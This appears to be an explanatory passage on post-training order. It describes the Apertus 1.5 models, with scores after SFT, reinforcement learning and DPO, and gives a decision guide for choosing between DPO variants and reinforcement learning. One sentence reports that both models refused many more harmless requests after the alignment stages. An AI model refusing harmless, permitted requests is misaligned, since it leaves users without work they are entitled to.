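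Apertus used DPO after reinforcement learning, rather than before it, to make the models more truthful, helpful and honest, and better at following instructions. At 70 billion parameters, reinforcement learning had cut responses from 367 to 253 tokens, and online DPO alone left them short and brittle. The developers therefore added offline DPO before online DPO at this size only, which restored the length. The small model also had a brief final stage of training to follow a published charter of values.

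| Apertus 1.5 | After SFT | After reinforcement learning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, development tests | 47.3 | 49.3 | 54.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, held-out tests | 48.2 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| 70 billion parameters, development tests | 52.2 | 55.3 | 61.2 |
| 70 billion parameters, held-out tests | 53.2 | 55.7 | 56.4 |

The developers used the development tests, but not the held-out ones, to choose checkpoints and settings. For the larger model, DPO raised the average score by 5.9 points on the development tests and by only 0.7 on the held-out tests. Some of that difference may come from tuning to the development tests. But the six held-out tests cover knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, not chat, where DPO helped most. Both models refused many more harmless requests after the alignment stages.

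No project has published a full comparison of running DPO before reinforcement learning with running it after, using the same model, data and budget. Existing recipes suggest the order should depend on what the model lacks. DPO makes sense first if the model doesn't yet produce the behaviour the rewards are meant to strengthen, and second if the model solves problems but presents its answers badly.

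### A decision guide

| Situation | Reasonable first choice |
|---|---|
| A fixed set of comparisons, and no reliable way to judge new responses | One pass of offline DPO, from an SFT model that writes similar responses |
| A reliable judge, and hardware for sampling | Online DPO |
| A reward model whose scores show how much better one answer is | GRPO or PPO, since DPO uses only the order |
| Answers that a program can check | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with DPO before or after it |
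| A policy that rarely writes the kind of answer people want | Offline pairs with responses from other models, then online training |
| Little money for either data or computing | Offline DPO on a public dataset, with a few hundred fresh judgments to test the result |

A team that can't decide between online DPO and reinforcement learning can run both briefly from the same checkpoint, with the same prompts and judge, and compare them on tests not used in tuning. If suitable preference pairs already exist, offline DPO takes less compute to try first, and the resulting model can still be the starting point for either method.
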